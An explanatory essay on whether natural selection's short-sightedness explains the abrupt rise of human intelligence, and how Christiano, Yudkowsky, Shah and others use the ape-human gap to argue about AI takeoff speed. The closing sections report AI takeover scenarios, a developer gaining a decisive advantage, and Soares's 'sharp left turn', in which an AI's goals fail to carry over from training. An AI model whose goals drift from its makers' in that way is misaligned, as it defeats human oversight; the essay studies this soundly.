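# Does Evolution's Short-Sightedness Explain the Sudden Rise of Human Intelligence?

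## What happened between apes and humans, and why it is used to predict AI

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived several million years ago. Chimpanzees today use simple tools and live in complicated social groups, as that ancestor probably did, while humans have developed writing, mathematics, vaccines and spacecraft. Few people dispute that the gap is large or that it opened quickly by the standards of evolution, but they disagree about why. One explanation is that natural selection favors only what helps an organism reproduce soon, so the abilities behind culture and science may have remained undeveloped for a very long time even if they were fairly easy to evolve. Some people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) treat the human case as evidence that machines could improve very suddenly.

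### From the last shared ancestor to science

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. Other estimates, collected in *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes*, range from about 5 million years to more than 10 million. The earliest hominins, the members of the human line after the split, had brains of around 350 millilitres. Stone tools appeared roughly three million years ago. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* dates *Homo habilis*, an early member of the human genus, to a little over two million years ago and *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000 years ago. By the late Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, the average human brain had reached 1,499 millilitres, according to the review *Endocranial volumes and human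 evolution*. Farming began around 9000 BC, and science as an organised practice of measurement and experiment is a few centuries old. The period since farming began is about a fifth of one per cent of the time since the split.

It is hard to say how much biological change lies behind all this. Human and chimpanzee genomes are usually said to differ by about 1 per cent. Using far more complete sequences, Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome either doesn't align with another ape's or aligns only in a complicated way. Much of that comes from repetitive stretches that change quickly, and some from the difficulty of aligning them, so the larger figure is not evidence that the brains differ more than people thought. Even a small genetic difference could have a large effect on the brain, because a few genes can matter a great deal. Yoo and colleagues also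 list several human-specific genes that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex.

People who argue from apes to AI usually rely on anatomy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, compare ape and human brains in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both brains have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and the human brain has no extra module for engineering. The wiring differs, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main visible difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger.

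### How natural selection works, and why it is short-sighted

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* illustrates this with a herd of deer. Faster deer escape predators more often, so they leave more young on average. Their young tend to be fast too, so the herd's average speed rises over the generations without any plan.

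Evolution is short-sighted in two ways. The plainer one is that a trait spreads because of its effect on reproduction in the present environment, whatever it might lead to later. For example, self-fertilisation can spread within a plant species because it gives an immediate advantage to the plants that can do it. Yet *Lineage Selection and the Maintenance of Sex* reports that only species whose members breed with one another last in the long run. The same article describes spiders that live in cooperative groups, which benefit from cooperation at first but later suffer from inbreeding.

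The other kind of short-sightedness concerns who benefits. Selection acts mainly on differences between individuals, so a benefit that falls equally on everyone in a group does little to spread the trait that produced it. A small invented case shows how complete the failure can be. Suppose that half the members of a band of early humans have an inherited inclination to teach. They show every child in the band how to dig for roots, and the time this takes costs them 1 per cent of the offspring they would otherwise have raised. All the children eat better, so the number of surviving offspring rises in every family by the same factor, *b*. If *p* is the teachers' share of the band and *c* the cost of teaching, the teachers' share in the next generation is

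*p′* = *p*(1 − *c*)*b* / [*p*(1 − *c*)*b* + (1 − *p*)*b*] = *p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

The benefit cancels out, so whether it is 2 per cent or 200 per cent, the teachers' share falls from 50 per cent to about 27 per cent after a hundred generations. The formula also leaves out anything that teaching might lead to ten thousand years later, such as boats or medicine. Read the Sequences, a web edition of Yudkowsky's essays, gives an extreme example in which a "Frodo gene" becomes rarer because its carrier dies saving the whole species from extinction.

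The result depends on the benefit being shared evenly. If parents teach mainly their own children, who are likely to share their inclination to teach, teaching can spread. Competition between groups can also favour teaching. The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha recounts Darwin's suggestion that tribes with many self-sacrificing members would defeat tribes with few, even though self-sacrificing members do worse than their selfish neighbours within any one tribe. Whether the trait spreads overall depends on which effect is stronger. Evolution therefore tends to neglect group benefits, with exceptions that biologists have argued over since Darwin.

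Evolution's lack of foresight is a stricter limit. Selection also acts over long periods, as lineages with traits that are harmful in the long run die out, but it removes them only after the harm has occurred. It cannot preserve a promising trait through a period when the trait gives no advantage because, as *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* observes, a lineage must survive the short term to survive the long term.

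Here, *selection target* means the quantity that determines which variants are kept. Philosophers of biology often use "target of selection" for the thing that survives, such as an individual deer, but the definition used here is more useful for comparing evolution with AI. In evolution, the selection target is reproductive success, so speed in deer or intelligence in apes improves only to the extent that it happens to help them reproduce. In AI, the selection target may be the objective that a training process optimises, a score on a test, or usefulness to customers.

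### What humans accumulated

Much of what separates a modern human from a chimpanzee is knowledge inherited from earlier generations. *Cumulative culture* is the knowledge and techniques that people build up over generations, beyond what one individual could invent alone. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) finds that researchers define the term in several ways, and reduces it to a repeating cycle in which an individual or group changes a behaviour, others learn the change, the change improves performance, and further changes build on it. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared this to a ratchet, which turns one way and does not slip back.

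The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, whom Mesoudi and Thornton quote, pointed out how much people rely on such knowledge. The !Kung of the Kalahari desert need to know which plants are edible in which season, how to find water and how to make arrow poison. The Inuit have the same kind of brain but need entirely different knowledge for the Arctic.

Many animals learn from others, but that alone is not cumulative culture. Meerkat pups can learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which experimenters introduced, but no meerkat improves on the practice. Simple forms of the full cycle do exist in other species. In one experiment, homing pigeons flew in pairs, and the experimenters repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a novice. After five such "generations", the routes were shorter than those of birds that had flown alone or with an unchanging partner.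 So the claim that only humans have cumulative culture is too strong, at least on this minimal definition. However, the pigeons improved a single skill with a fixed best solution, whereas much human culture has no such limit.

### Smooth on one measure, abrupt on another

Whether the change from apes to humans was a jump depends on what one measures. A *discontinuity* is a gain on a stated measure that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the time it took. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group's discussion of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), gives the example of computer chess. The best programs in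 2007 gained in one step what would earlier have taken a little over five years.

The group excludes cases in which a measure rises from zero for the first time, because every measure that starts at zero does this once, and the jump is infinitely large by definition. The number of scientific theories, for example, was zero until humans came up with the first one, so that rise is little evidence of an abrupt change. A fair test needs a measure that was already changing before humans appeared.

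Brain size is one candidate explanation for the rise of human intelligence. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 fossil skulls and found gradual growth within species, faster in the more recent ones. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes less steady growth, with long standstills. Either way, the fourfold increase took millions of years, and according to that review, average brain size has shrunk somewhat since its Palaeolithic peak. Farming and science therefore arrived after brains had stopped getting bigger, so what people could do did not rise in step with brain volume.

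Yudkowsky and Soares use a clearer example from physics. In a lump of uranium, each free neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If every hundred neutrons lead on average to 99 in the next round, a thousand of them dwindle to nothing within a thousand rounds. If every hundred lead to 101, the thousand become about 21 million. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and the rate of multiplication differs by only about 2 per cent. Examples like this show that gradual causes can have sudden effects, but not that intelligence works this way.

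The word *takeoff*, meaning the period in which AI's effects go from modest to transformative, is ambiguous in the same way. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a relative test, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

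Daniel Kokotajlo, in an analysis for AI Impacts, asked whether history contains anything faster than "slow" on Christiano's test, stretched to longer periods. He found two apparent cases. World output doubled between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of farming, and there is no record of an earlier doubling in as little as 24,000 years. It then doubled again between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. Estimates of prehistoric output are very rough, so neither case is strong evidence. But they do show that the two definitions can give opposite answers, because a change that took six thousand years was abrupt by Christiano's relative test and extremely slow by Bostrom's. AI could likewise develop slowly as a technology and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which the AI-driven part grows steadily from a tiny base, so that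 total output hardly responds until AI is close to transforming it.

### The inference from apes to AI

The argument that connects the two subjects is short. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, opens *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) with a version of it that he calls intuitively compelling, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a more recent one. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The human and chimpanzee lines separated only a few million years ago, which is a short time in the history of animals with brains.
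2. The biological changes since then were modest: much the same brain, three or four times larger, with some rewiring.
3. The gain in capability was enormous.
4. So a modest change to a mind can, at least sometimes, produce an enormous gain in what it can do.
5. AI developers make changes of comparable or greater size within a few years. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion.
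6. So AI may at some point become far more capable very abruptly.

The dates and the size of the gap are reasonably secure. The claim that the biological changes were modest is a judgement about gross anatomy, and nobody knows which changes mattered. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, suggesting that it may have been communication, abstract thought, or several things that each had to become good enough. AI Impacts questions whether the gain belongs to individual brains at all, or mostly to groups that can share what their members learn through language. If it belongs to groups, the comparison between one brain and one AI model is much weaker. Even if an individual brain did improve greatly in a short time, a process with a different selection target would not necessarily produce improvement in the same way.

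Three positions have developed in response to these doubts, and more than one could be partly right. Christiano argues that evolution mostly selected for other things until a late change in what it rewarded, which made the human case abrupt. AI developers who pursue useful abilities throughout should therefore see steadier progress. Yudkowsky holds that the design space of minds, meaning the set of possible minds, has places where a small change in design brings a very large gain in capability, and that AI research could come upon one as evolution did. The third view, which draws on the study of cultural evolution, is that a new way of passing on knowledge emerged, so discoveries that would once have died with their discoverers began to accumulate.

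## The case that selection was not aiming at culture or science

Christiano's explanation of the human jump is part of a larger argument about AI. He starts from the history of technology, in which people could usually make a much worse version of something before they could make a very good one. His examples in a 2018 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, were bad computers before fast ones and unreliable, expensive explosives before very big ones. If AI follows the same pattern, the first systems able to transform the world will arrive after somewhat weaker systems have already changed it a great deal.

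Humans and chimpanzees look like an exception. Chimpanzees have much the same brain structures as humans, yet they lack even a crude form of science. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) attributed the exception to what natural selection was rewarding. Selection always favored reproductive success, but the abilities that contributed to it changed. If that is why humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees so quickly, the human case is weak evidence that intelligence itself improves in jumps. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel described the essay as "pretty influential" in changing views among people who worry about AI.

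### What selection rewarded in apes

Christiano argues that selection among chimpanzees did not mainly favour the abilities that later gave humans their advantage, such as making technology, doing science and accumulating culture. These abilities overlapped somewhat with the ones chimpanzees needed, and he says this overlap is the only reason evolution produced humans. But because the overlap was small, we shouldn't be surprised if some simple change to a chimpanzee would make it much better at technology or at building on what others know. Such a change could have been available for millions of years without spreading, because it did little for the animals that had it.

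One could check this account by comparing humans with chimpanzees at the things apes do. If selection made apes steadily better at those things, humans should be better at them than chimpanzees, but not by an astonishing margin. Christiano thinks this is true, and he compares the gap with those between chimpanzees and gibbons or between lemurs and squirrels. This is his judgement, and he gives no measurements.

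In the interview, he doubted that monkeys would ever build a spacefaring civilisation, however long they were left alone. He pointed less to stupidity than to how they treat one another, how they imitate, and how often they forget what one of them has learned. An animal could improve in these respects without becoming much better at solving problems alone.

The essay relies on both kinds of short-sightedness, the lack of foresight and the neglect of group benefits. Christiano writes that individual humans "barely benefit at all" from passing on what they know. This is the most doubtful biological claim in the argument, since parents do gain an evolutionary benefit from teaching their own children.

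### How the rewards could change quickly

How much a skill helps an animal depends on its other traits and its surroundings. An ape that is good at copying others gains little if none of them knows anything worth copying, but much more once a few of its neighbours can strike a sharp flake from a stone. Selection can therefore begin to favour an ability it had long not favoured, and the ability may then improve rapidly even though selection is no stronger than before.

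In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo mentions other cases of this kind in biology. Invasive species can multiply suddenly when they reach a new place. In runaway sexual selection, a preference for some feature in a mate, such as a long tail, makes the feature worth having, and the preference and the feature then reinforce each other. Ngo thinks it is more reasonable to describe both cases as changes in what selection rewards than as a species rapidly becoming fitter in the same environment. The mechanism is therefore familiar, but these cases do not establish that it operated in human ancestors.

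Christiano generalises from this that the quantity evolution selects for changes smoothly, but any other quantity can change very abruptly. He thinks the same is true of human technology, and his example is the number of books in the world. It rose abruptly because books went from being an inefficient way of doing something to an efficient one, and nobody had been trying to maximise their number. He expects no such jump in how fast information travels, or in how many facts a person who sets out to learn facts will know, because people care about those things directly. He gives no figures for these, and printing presumably made information spread faster too, so the contrast may be less clear than he suggests.

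Christiano considers nuclear weapons by far the strongest exception to the rule, since people already wanted bigger explosions before 1945. He argues that there were good reasons to expect that jump, far better than those people give for expecting one in AI, and that most accounts exaggerate its size. Computer chess also jumped in 2007 on a measure that programmers had been trying to improve for decades. Direct effort seems to make abrupt change less likely, but not impossible.

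### Why AI development might be different

Christiano argues that AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful the whole time, so AI development would have no equivalent of the long period in which evolution was not selecting for culture and science. He concludes that progress in usefulness is "much more likely to be linear". He cannot mean strictly linear, because he expects AI progress to accelerate. He means that usefulness will not depart sharply from its earlier trend.

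Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an annotated reading of the essay followed by a debate, explains how this would work for generality, the capacity to master many kinds of problem. If generality makes an AI far more useful, designers will want it early and will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. The first general systems should therefore be weak. Evolution made no such trade for science, because being slightly scientific did not help an ape reproduce.

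Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters in many small steps, each of which improves its score on some objective. Christiano accepts that, while a single system is being trained, an ability is often irrelevant to the score for a while and then starts to matter, much as he thinks happened in apes. But he claims this does not happen to the research community as a whole, which goes on wanting useful systems whatever happens in one training run.

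### An invented example

Simple numbers show how a steady process can produce an abrupt result. Suppose that selection raises the foraging skill of a line of apes by 1 unit per period. Technological ability does nothing for reproduction at first, but it rises by 0.1 units per period anyway, because a better forager is also a slightly better toolmaker. It is a *by-product ability*, meaning one that arises because traits selected for something else happen to support it. After period 20 the circumstances change, technological ability begins to pay, and selection now raises it directly by 1 unit per period. If *T* is technological ability and *t* the number of periods,

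*T* = 0.1*t* up to period 20, and *T* = 2 + (*t* − 20) after that.

The table compares this with a line of apes in which selection favours technological ability from the start.

| Period | Technological ability, favoured only after period 20 | Technological ability, favoured from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 20 |
| 25 | 7 | 25 |
| 30 | 12 | 30 |

Someone extending the trend from the first 20 periods would expect technological ability to reach 3 by period 30, but it reaches 12. The gain of 10 units in the last ten periods would have taken 100 periods at the earlier rate. Selection adds 1 unit per period to whatever it favours both before and after period 20, so the tenfold increase in the rate comes entirely from the change in what it favours. In the right-hand column, the rate stays the same throughout.

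The example assumes that technological ability could have risen by 1 unit per period from the beginning if selection had favoured it. Suppose instead that selection favours both abilities from the start, but technological ability cannot rise faster than 0.1 per period until foraging skill, which here stands for general intelligence, has reached 20. Technological ability would still be 2 after 20 periods and 12 after 30. Both accounts produce the same history, so we can't tell from the history alone which is right. But a breeder, or an AI developer, who wants technological ability from the first day would see steady progress in the original version, whereas in the altered version progress would be slow until period 20 and then suddenly ten times faster.

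Ngo proposed a thought experiment about this difference. In the discussion of his post, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, he imagined people breeding monkeys and always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who defended Christiano's argument, thought the monkeys would progress much more smoothly than human ancestors did, as long as the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that their progress would be about as abrupt. Shah's condition matters a great deal because at first no monkey would be making any visible progress towards a civilisation, so breeders who looked only for that would have no basis for choosing among them.

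### Shah's restatement

In the same 2020 discussion, Shah summarized the argument by comparing what evolution and AI developers reward. He said that "culture is not myopically good for fitness", meaning that a little culture gives an individual no immediate reproductive advantage. People, by contrast, reward AI systems for being useful, and the ability to accumulate knowledge is useful.

This version does not require AI developers to be cleverer than evolution. Shah said he would expect continuous progress even if people were just as "dumb" at improving AI systems as evolution was at improving animals, as long as they kept judging the systems by their usefulness. So pointing out that researchers make mistakes and miss good ideas isn't enough to refute the argument.

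Ngo summarised Christiano as claiming that evolution was abrupt because it was "dumb in certain ways". Shah corrected him, saying that "evolution wasn't trying, not that it was dumb". He added that he would rather drop words like "trying" and "dumb" and speak only of what selection favours. In those terms, selection did not favour the beginnings of culture in apes, but AI developers will favour the corresponding abilities in machines.

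Ngo treated the disagreement as partly about wording. He noted that culture eventually did a great deal for human reproduction, so we can say either that evolution wasn't selecting for culture or that it was selecting for fitness badly. Shah agreed that the second description isn't false, but he thought it a poor guide to what will happen next. The choice of description also affects what we should ask about AI. If evolution was bad at finding improvements, we should ask whether AI researchers are too, whereas if selection favoured other things, we should ask whether developers reward the right abilities. Ngo doubts they always will.

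Shah illustrated his point with a physics student who learns a good deal of mathematics because physics requires it, but never studies abstract algebra for its own sake. Later the student wants to do new research in general relativity, studies abstract algebra to understand the mathematics better, and learns it much faster than most beginners. The student's ability in abstract algebra rises suddenly, but their ability in physics does not. If the student had started with abstract algebra, their ability in it would not have risen suddenly either. Shah said it would be odd to call the late start an oversight, because the student was trying to learn physics.

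In the example with invented numbers, the apes improve at technology after period 20 only as fast as they would have from the start, but the physicist in the analogy learns algebra faster than a beginner would, thanks to years of related practice. If human ancestors were like the physicist, their earlier evolution had already built much of what culture and science need, which is partly why the later change was fast. The same could happen in AI if developers neglected some ability for years and then turned to it with very capable systems. Progress on that ability would be abrupt, even if overall usefulness had risen smoothly.

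### A crow designed for science

If evolution did not select for scientific ability, the human brain may be an inefficient way of doing science. Christiano explored this in the interview with a rough ladder of animals, from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans. Each step stands for about ten times as much computation, so a crow has about a hundredth of a human's. He warned that the ladder is not accurate and that he uses it only to make the idea concrete.

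He thought an AI at the level of a crow would already be worth a lot of money, because animals like that control their bodies well enough for work in factories, warehouses and construction. He also said it was "quite conceivable" that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would do both much better than humans.

Christiano supported this with the example of chess. A program using far less computation than an insect's brain can beat any human player at chess, which people once thought drew on the whole of human intelligence. Humans play it with abilities that evolved for handling objects, planning and dealing with one another, and these are a clumsy substitute for a procedure built for the game. Science is also far from anything human brains evolved to do. Christiano accepted that science uses them better than chess does, but said that nobody knew how much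 better.

The comparison with chess is suggestive, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, while much of science consists of working out which problem to solve. The crow is therefore best taken as an illustration of how little we may be able to learn from the human example about the minimum requirements for science. The crow example also bears on the speed of AI takeoff. Christiano thinks that if evolution had been selecting for civilisation, less intelligent animals would have built cruder civilisations earlier. By analogy, AI should begin to transform the economy while still much less capable than humans in many ways.

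### Differences among people

A reader of *Takeoff speeds* raised a harder case. The mathematician John von Neumann, who did major work in quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design, had a brain about the same size as anyone else's, yet an average person is much worse at creating technology. The biological difference between two humans is far smaller than the one between humans and chimpanzees, and it is harder to argue that evolution had been selecting for something else.

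Christiano answered that his argument still applies, but a little less strongly. Selection has favoured technological ability more in humans than it ever did in chimpanzees, though it has still mostly favoured other things. He added that selection has probably favoured running more than scientific ability, yet runners also differ widely. In one half-marathon, the standard deviation of finishing times was more than a tenth of the total time, so large differences between people are not unique to science. He noted that training and who enters such races make the figures hard to interpret.

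He then asked how long engineers had taken to raise the land speed record by 50 per cent, a gain he thought comparable to the gap between an ordinary person and von Neumann. The gains had come closer together than he expected. He admitted that this seemed to undermine his point and that he now thought the analogy was poor.

The objection does show that small biological differences can go with very large differences in achievement, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of change. We can't infer from the wide variation among people at any one time how quickly a process directed at improving the average would move the average from one end of the range to the other.

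### Explaining the jump and predicting AI

Christiano's argument applies to both human history and AI, and it could hold for one but not the other. On his account, the jump in human intelligence came late because, for most of the time, the relevant abilities did little to help the animals that had them reproduce. It was fast because, once those abilities did help, simple improvements were available that selection had not yet used.

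The prediction that AI will progress smoothly also assumes that developers reward the right abilities throughout and that usefulness rises smoothly when people pursue it. The support for the second assumption comes from the history of technology, not from apes. Someone could therefore expect either leaps or smooth progress in AI based on how they think technologies usually advance, whether or not they accept Christiano's account of chimpanzees.

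The difference between chimpanzees and humans doesn't fit the normal pattern of technological development. This could be because intelligence is unlike other technologies, or because evolution and engineers optimize for different things. Christiano finds the second explanation "much more parsimonious", and adds that the more plausible it was to begin with, the less we can learn about intelligence from the human case. Yudkowsky agrees that evolution was not selecting for generality, but replies that the jump is still evidence of what kinds of mind are possible.

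Christiano treats the human case as weak evidence but does not dismiss it. In the interview he said that if AI does go through a similar jump, he expects it to come before human-level intelligence and to lead to something considerably less capable than a human. What he calls a slow takeoff is still quite rapid. He found it plausible that only about two years would separate AI with very significant economic effects from AI that can do everything. Speed alone gave him the most sympathy for the opposing view. If AI systems advanced every three months by the equivalent of doubling an animal's brain, they would go from barely useful to giving their owner a decisive advantage over everyone else in a matter of months. He put the chance that the first developer of advanced AI gains such an advantage at between a quarter and a third, and guessed that people who expect a fast takeoff would say two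 thirds.

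## The case that the jump reveals how minds are built

Yudkowsky disagrees with Christiano more about the implications of evolution than about evolution itself. In the annotated reading of *Takeoff speeds* that opens Yudkowsky and Christiano, he accepts that natural selection did not favour generality in chimpanzees or humans, and that the rise of generality should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim for it. People were already aiming for it in 2021, and his examples were GPT-3 and MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself board games and Atari video games. He thought both were general in an oddly shallow way, because each beat chimpanzees at a wide range of tasks without being as smart as a chimpanzee.

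He even calls it "very plausibly true" that general AI will arrive early, in systems still weaker than humans. But he doesn't think progress would necessarily be slow after that. Once such a system had impressed people, its developers might give it a hundred times more computing power. It could also start with skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic.

Yudkowsky thinks we can still learn from the human case because evolution produced a general mind, which shows that such a mind was possible, whatever selection favoured.

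### Few genes, many domains

Building a nuclear power plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and other subjects that no early human practised, so natural selection can't have prepared people for each one separately. It shaped human brains for tasks like chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, and much the same brains could later learn these subjects. People also needed inventions such as writing and science, but these required no new biology, so they could spread far faster than genes.

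Yudkowsky concludes that there must be some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like animal that greatly widens what it can master. He thinks that in some places in design space, a small nudge to the design yields "a lump of capability". He reasons that selection changes a species by adding genes, that it can't add very many in a few million years, and that it was adding them to an animal whose existing genes had all done well in the life of an ape. Yet humans became able to work in a great many new domains.

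*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, supports this by noting that more or less the same human genes served for handaxes, spears, farming and nuclear reactors. If intelligence had no common structure, humans might have needed special brain equipment for reactors, just as bees have brains specialised for hives and cannot build dams.

A comparison with monkeys also supports this case. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the debate, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second came with language, mathematics and spaceships. If two fourfold increases can have such different effects, AI developers who have seen modest gains from enlarging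 a model several times can't be sure that the next enlargement will also bring modest gains. However, the comparison is equally consistent with something other than the number of neurons having made the difference.

### The charge that smoothness is only assumed

Christiano attributes the sudden rise of human intelligence to what evolution was selecting for, then goes back to expecting smooth progress in AI. Yudkowsky objects that if the human case doesn't carry over to AI, we lose one reason to expect a leap but don't gain a reason to expect there won't be one. He says one could write a mirror-image essay that takes fast takeoff as the default and shows that each argument for slow takeoff might fail.

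Yudkowsky wants Christiano to provide a curve of how much capability each unit of effort adds, one that produces a jump when selection ignores generality and steady progress when engineers pursue it. The invented example of apes in the previous section provides such a curve, but Yudkowsky doubts its assumption that technological ability could have risen just as fast from the beginning.

He also argues against the idea that a slightly worse version of an important technology will have a slightly smaller effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he points out that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added little to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in how well programs played.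 No ape drives a car with only ten times the human accident rate, although driving mostly requires vision and spatial sense.

The charge is only partly fair, because Christiano did offer a little positive evidence for smoothness, from the history of computers and explosives. Yudkowsky's own examples are not a random sample of inventions. Bitcoin in particular is a poor guide to technical progress, because people value a currency largely for how many others use it. Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one analogy with another. It adds that Yudkowsky says he prefers reasoning about mechanisms to reasoning by analogy, yet keeps returning to chimpanzees.

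In the debate, Christiano argued to Yudkowsky that if minds have such places in their design space, some AI products should jump from no value to enormous value before the final leap. Yudkowsky replied that regulation and slow institutions would keep many powerful systems from earning much money. Christiano came away thinking that they disagreed deeply about the end of the process but made similar predictions about what would come before it. Yudkowsky's view could still be true, but this similarity makes it hard to test before the leap happens.

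### What growing brains imply about further gains

Eight years before the debate, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had tried to infer the shape of such a curve from the fossil record. He wanted to know whether a mind that uses its intelligence to improve minds gains enough from each improvement to keep improving. In what he called an "intelligence fizzle", each further step takes exponentially more effort, so results grow only with the logarithm of the work and self-improvement soon dwindles.

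Yudkowsky's argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. The body could use that energy for its immune system or other functions. When a species is in rough evolutionary balance, the last unit of energy the brain uses should help reproduction about as much as it would elsewhere in the body. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. If additional thinking were of little use, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends the savings from more efficient bulbs on other things. Because hominid brains grew instead, Yudkowsky infers that better mental design made additional brain more worthwhile, and therefore that neither additional thinking nor additional neurons had sharply diminishing returns.

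A simple model shows what this inference needs. Let *x* be the energy that goes to the brain and *e* the mental work it gets from each unit, so that total mental work is *W* = *ex*. Let *B*(*W*) be the reproductive benefit of that work, *v* how much the circumstances reward it, and *c* the cost of a unit of energy. Selection then favours the value of *x* that makes

*vB*(*ex*) − *cx*

as large as possible. If the benefit is logarithmic, *B* = ln *W*, the best brain has *x* = *v*/*c*, and efficiency drops out altogether. If the benefit falls off more gently, say *B* = 2√*W*, the best brain has *x* = *v*²*e*/*c*². The table sets everything to 1 at the start and adds the case of an animal that needs a fixed amount of thinking and gains nothing from more.

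| Benefit of additional thinking | Brain at the start | Brain after efficiency doubles | Brain after the reward for thinking doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond a fixed need | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Square root | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The growth of the hominid brain rules out an early point at which more thinking became useless, but it does not show that returns were better than logarithmic. If efficiency were the only thing that changed, the brain would grow only if benefits fell off more slowly than a logarithm, and its growth would be evidence against a fizzle. But the last column shows that a brain with logarithmic benefits also grows if circumstances reward thinking more. More readily available energy, perhaps from a richer diet, would have the same effect. Christiano thinks the rewards did change, and Yudkowsky himself thought that selection on hominid brains had almost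 certainly intensified, because the more hominids did with their brains, the more their rivalry depended on them.

Yudkowsky's second argument is based on how mutations spread. In a population of *N* individuals, a mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations, while one with a 0.3 per cent advantage has a 0.6 per cent chance and takes about 8,750. If each improvement in hominid thinking had helped much less than the one before, evolution would have slowed sharply. But the record of brain sizes, tools and campfires looks to him like steady or somewhat accelerating progress.

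This argument sets a minimum for the reproductive advantage of each mutation, not for the improvement in thinking. If hominids competed to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a slight mental edge could have brought a large reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky accepts this, and notes that an AI trying to work out the shape of a protein gets no such outsized benefit from being slightly better.

He adds that if intelligence became much harder to improve as it grew, other species should have nearly caught up. Chimpanzees might have reached a simple form of language while humans were still developing grammar. By comparison, many species are poisonous, and none has far better poisons than all the rest. But humans once had close rivals. Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours, survived until roughly 40,000 years ago, so today's gap exists partly because close rivals died out.

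We can't tell from this how much more capable a mind becomes when it gets bigger but keeps the same design. Yudkowsky thought that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lay in how their brains work, since selection can change the size of an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size had been enough. The record does rule out the claim that human intelligence required a brain a hundred times larger than a chimpanzee's. But it doesn't show an upper limit on what a brain larger than ours could do, because the width of the birth canal may have constrained the size of human heads.

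People may also outdo chimpanzees mainly because they can talk and accumulate knowledge, a gain that an AI that already has human knowledge can't make again. Yudkowsky thought this objection stronger than the similar claim that humans have already reached full generality, which he doubted because plenty of people try and fail to understand linear algebra. He answered that a species this young is unlikely to be 99 per cent of the way past any threshold. People still pass on skills slowly through speech, whereas machines might copy them directly.

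### The sharp left turn and the 2025 book

Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases a forecast about AI on the human case. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he expects that some team will eventually build an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He calls the moment when a system starts to work well far outside its training a "sharp left turn". He says this needn't involve an AI that rewrites itself, since humans outstrip other animals without ever having been able to rewrite themselves.

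Soares also offers a reason why evolution could stumble on general intelligence without foresight. Minds can learn the same accurate and useful ways of thinking from many different problems, so he compares good thinking to a well that minds tend to slide into from many directions. There is no similar pull towards the goals an AI's makers want it to have. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but once humans could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review, also sets out the opposite case, that good behaviour carries over further than ability.

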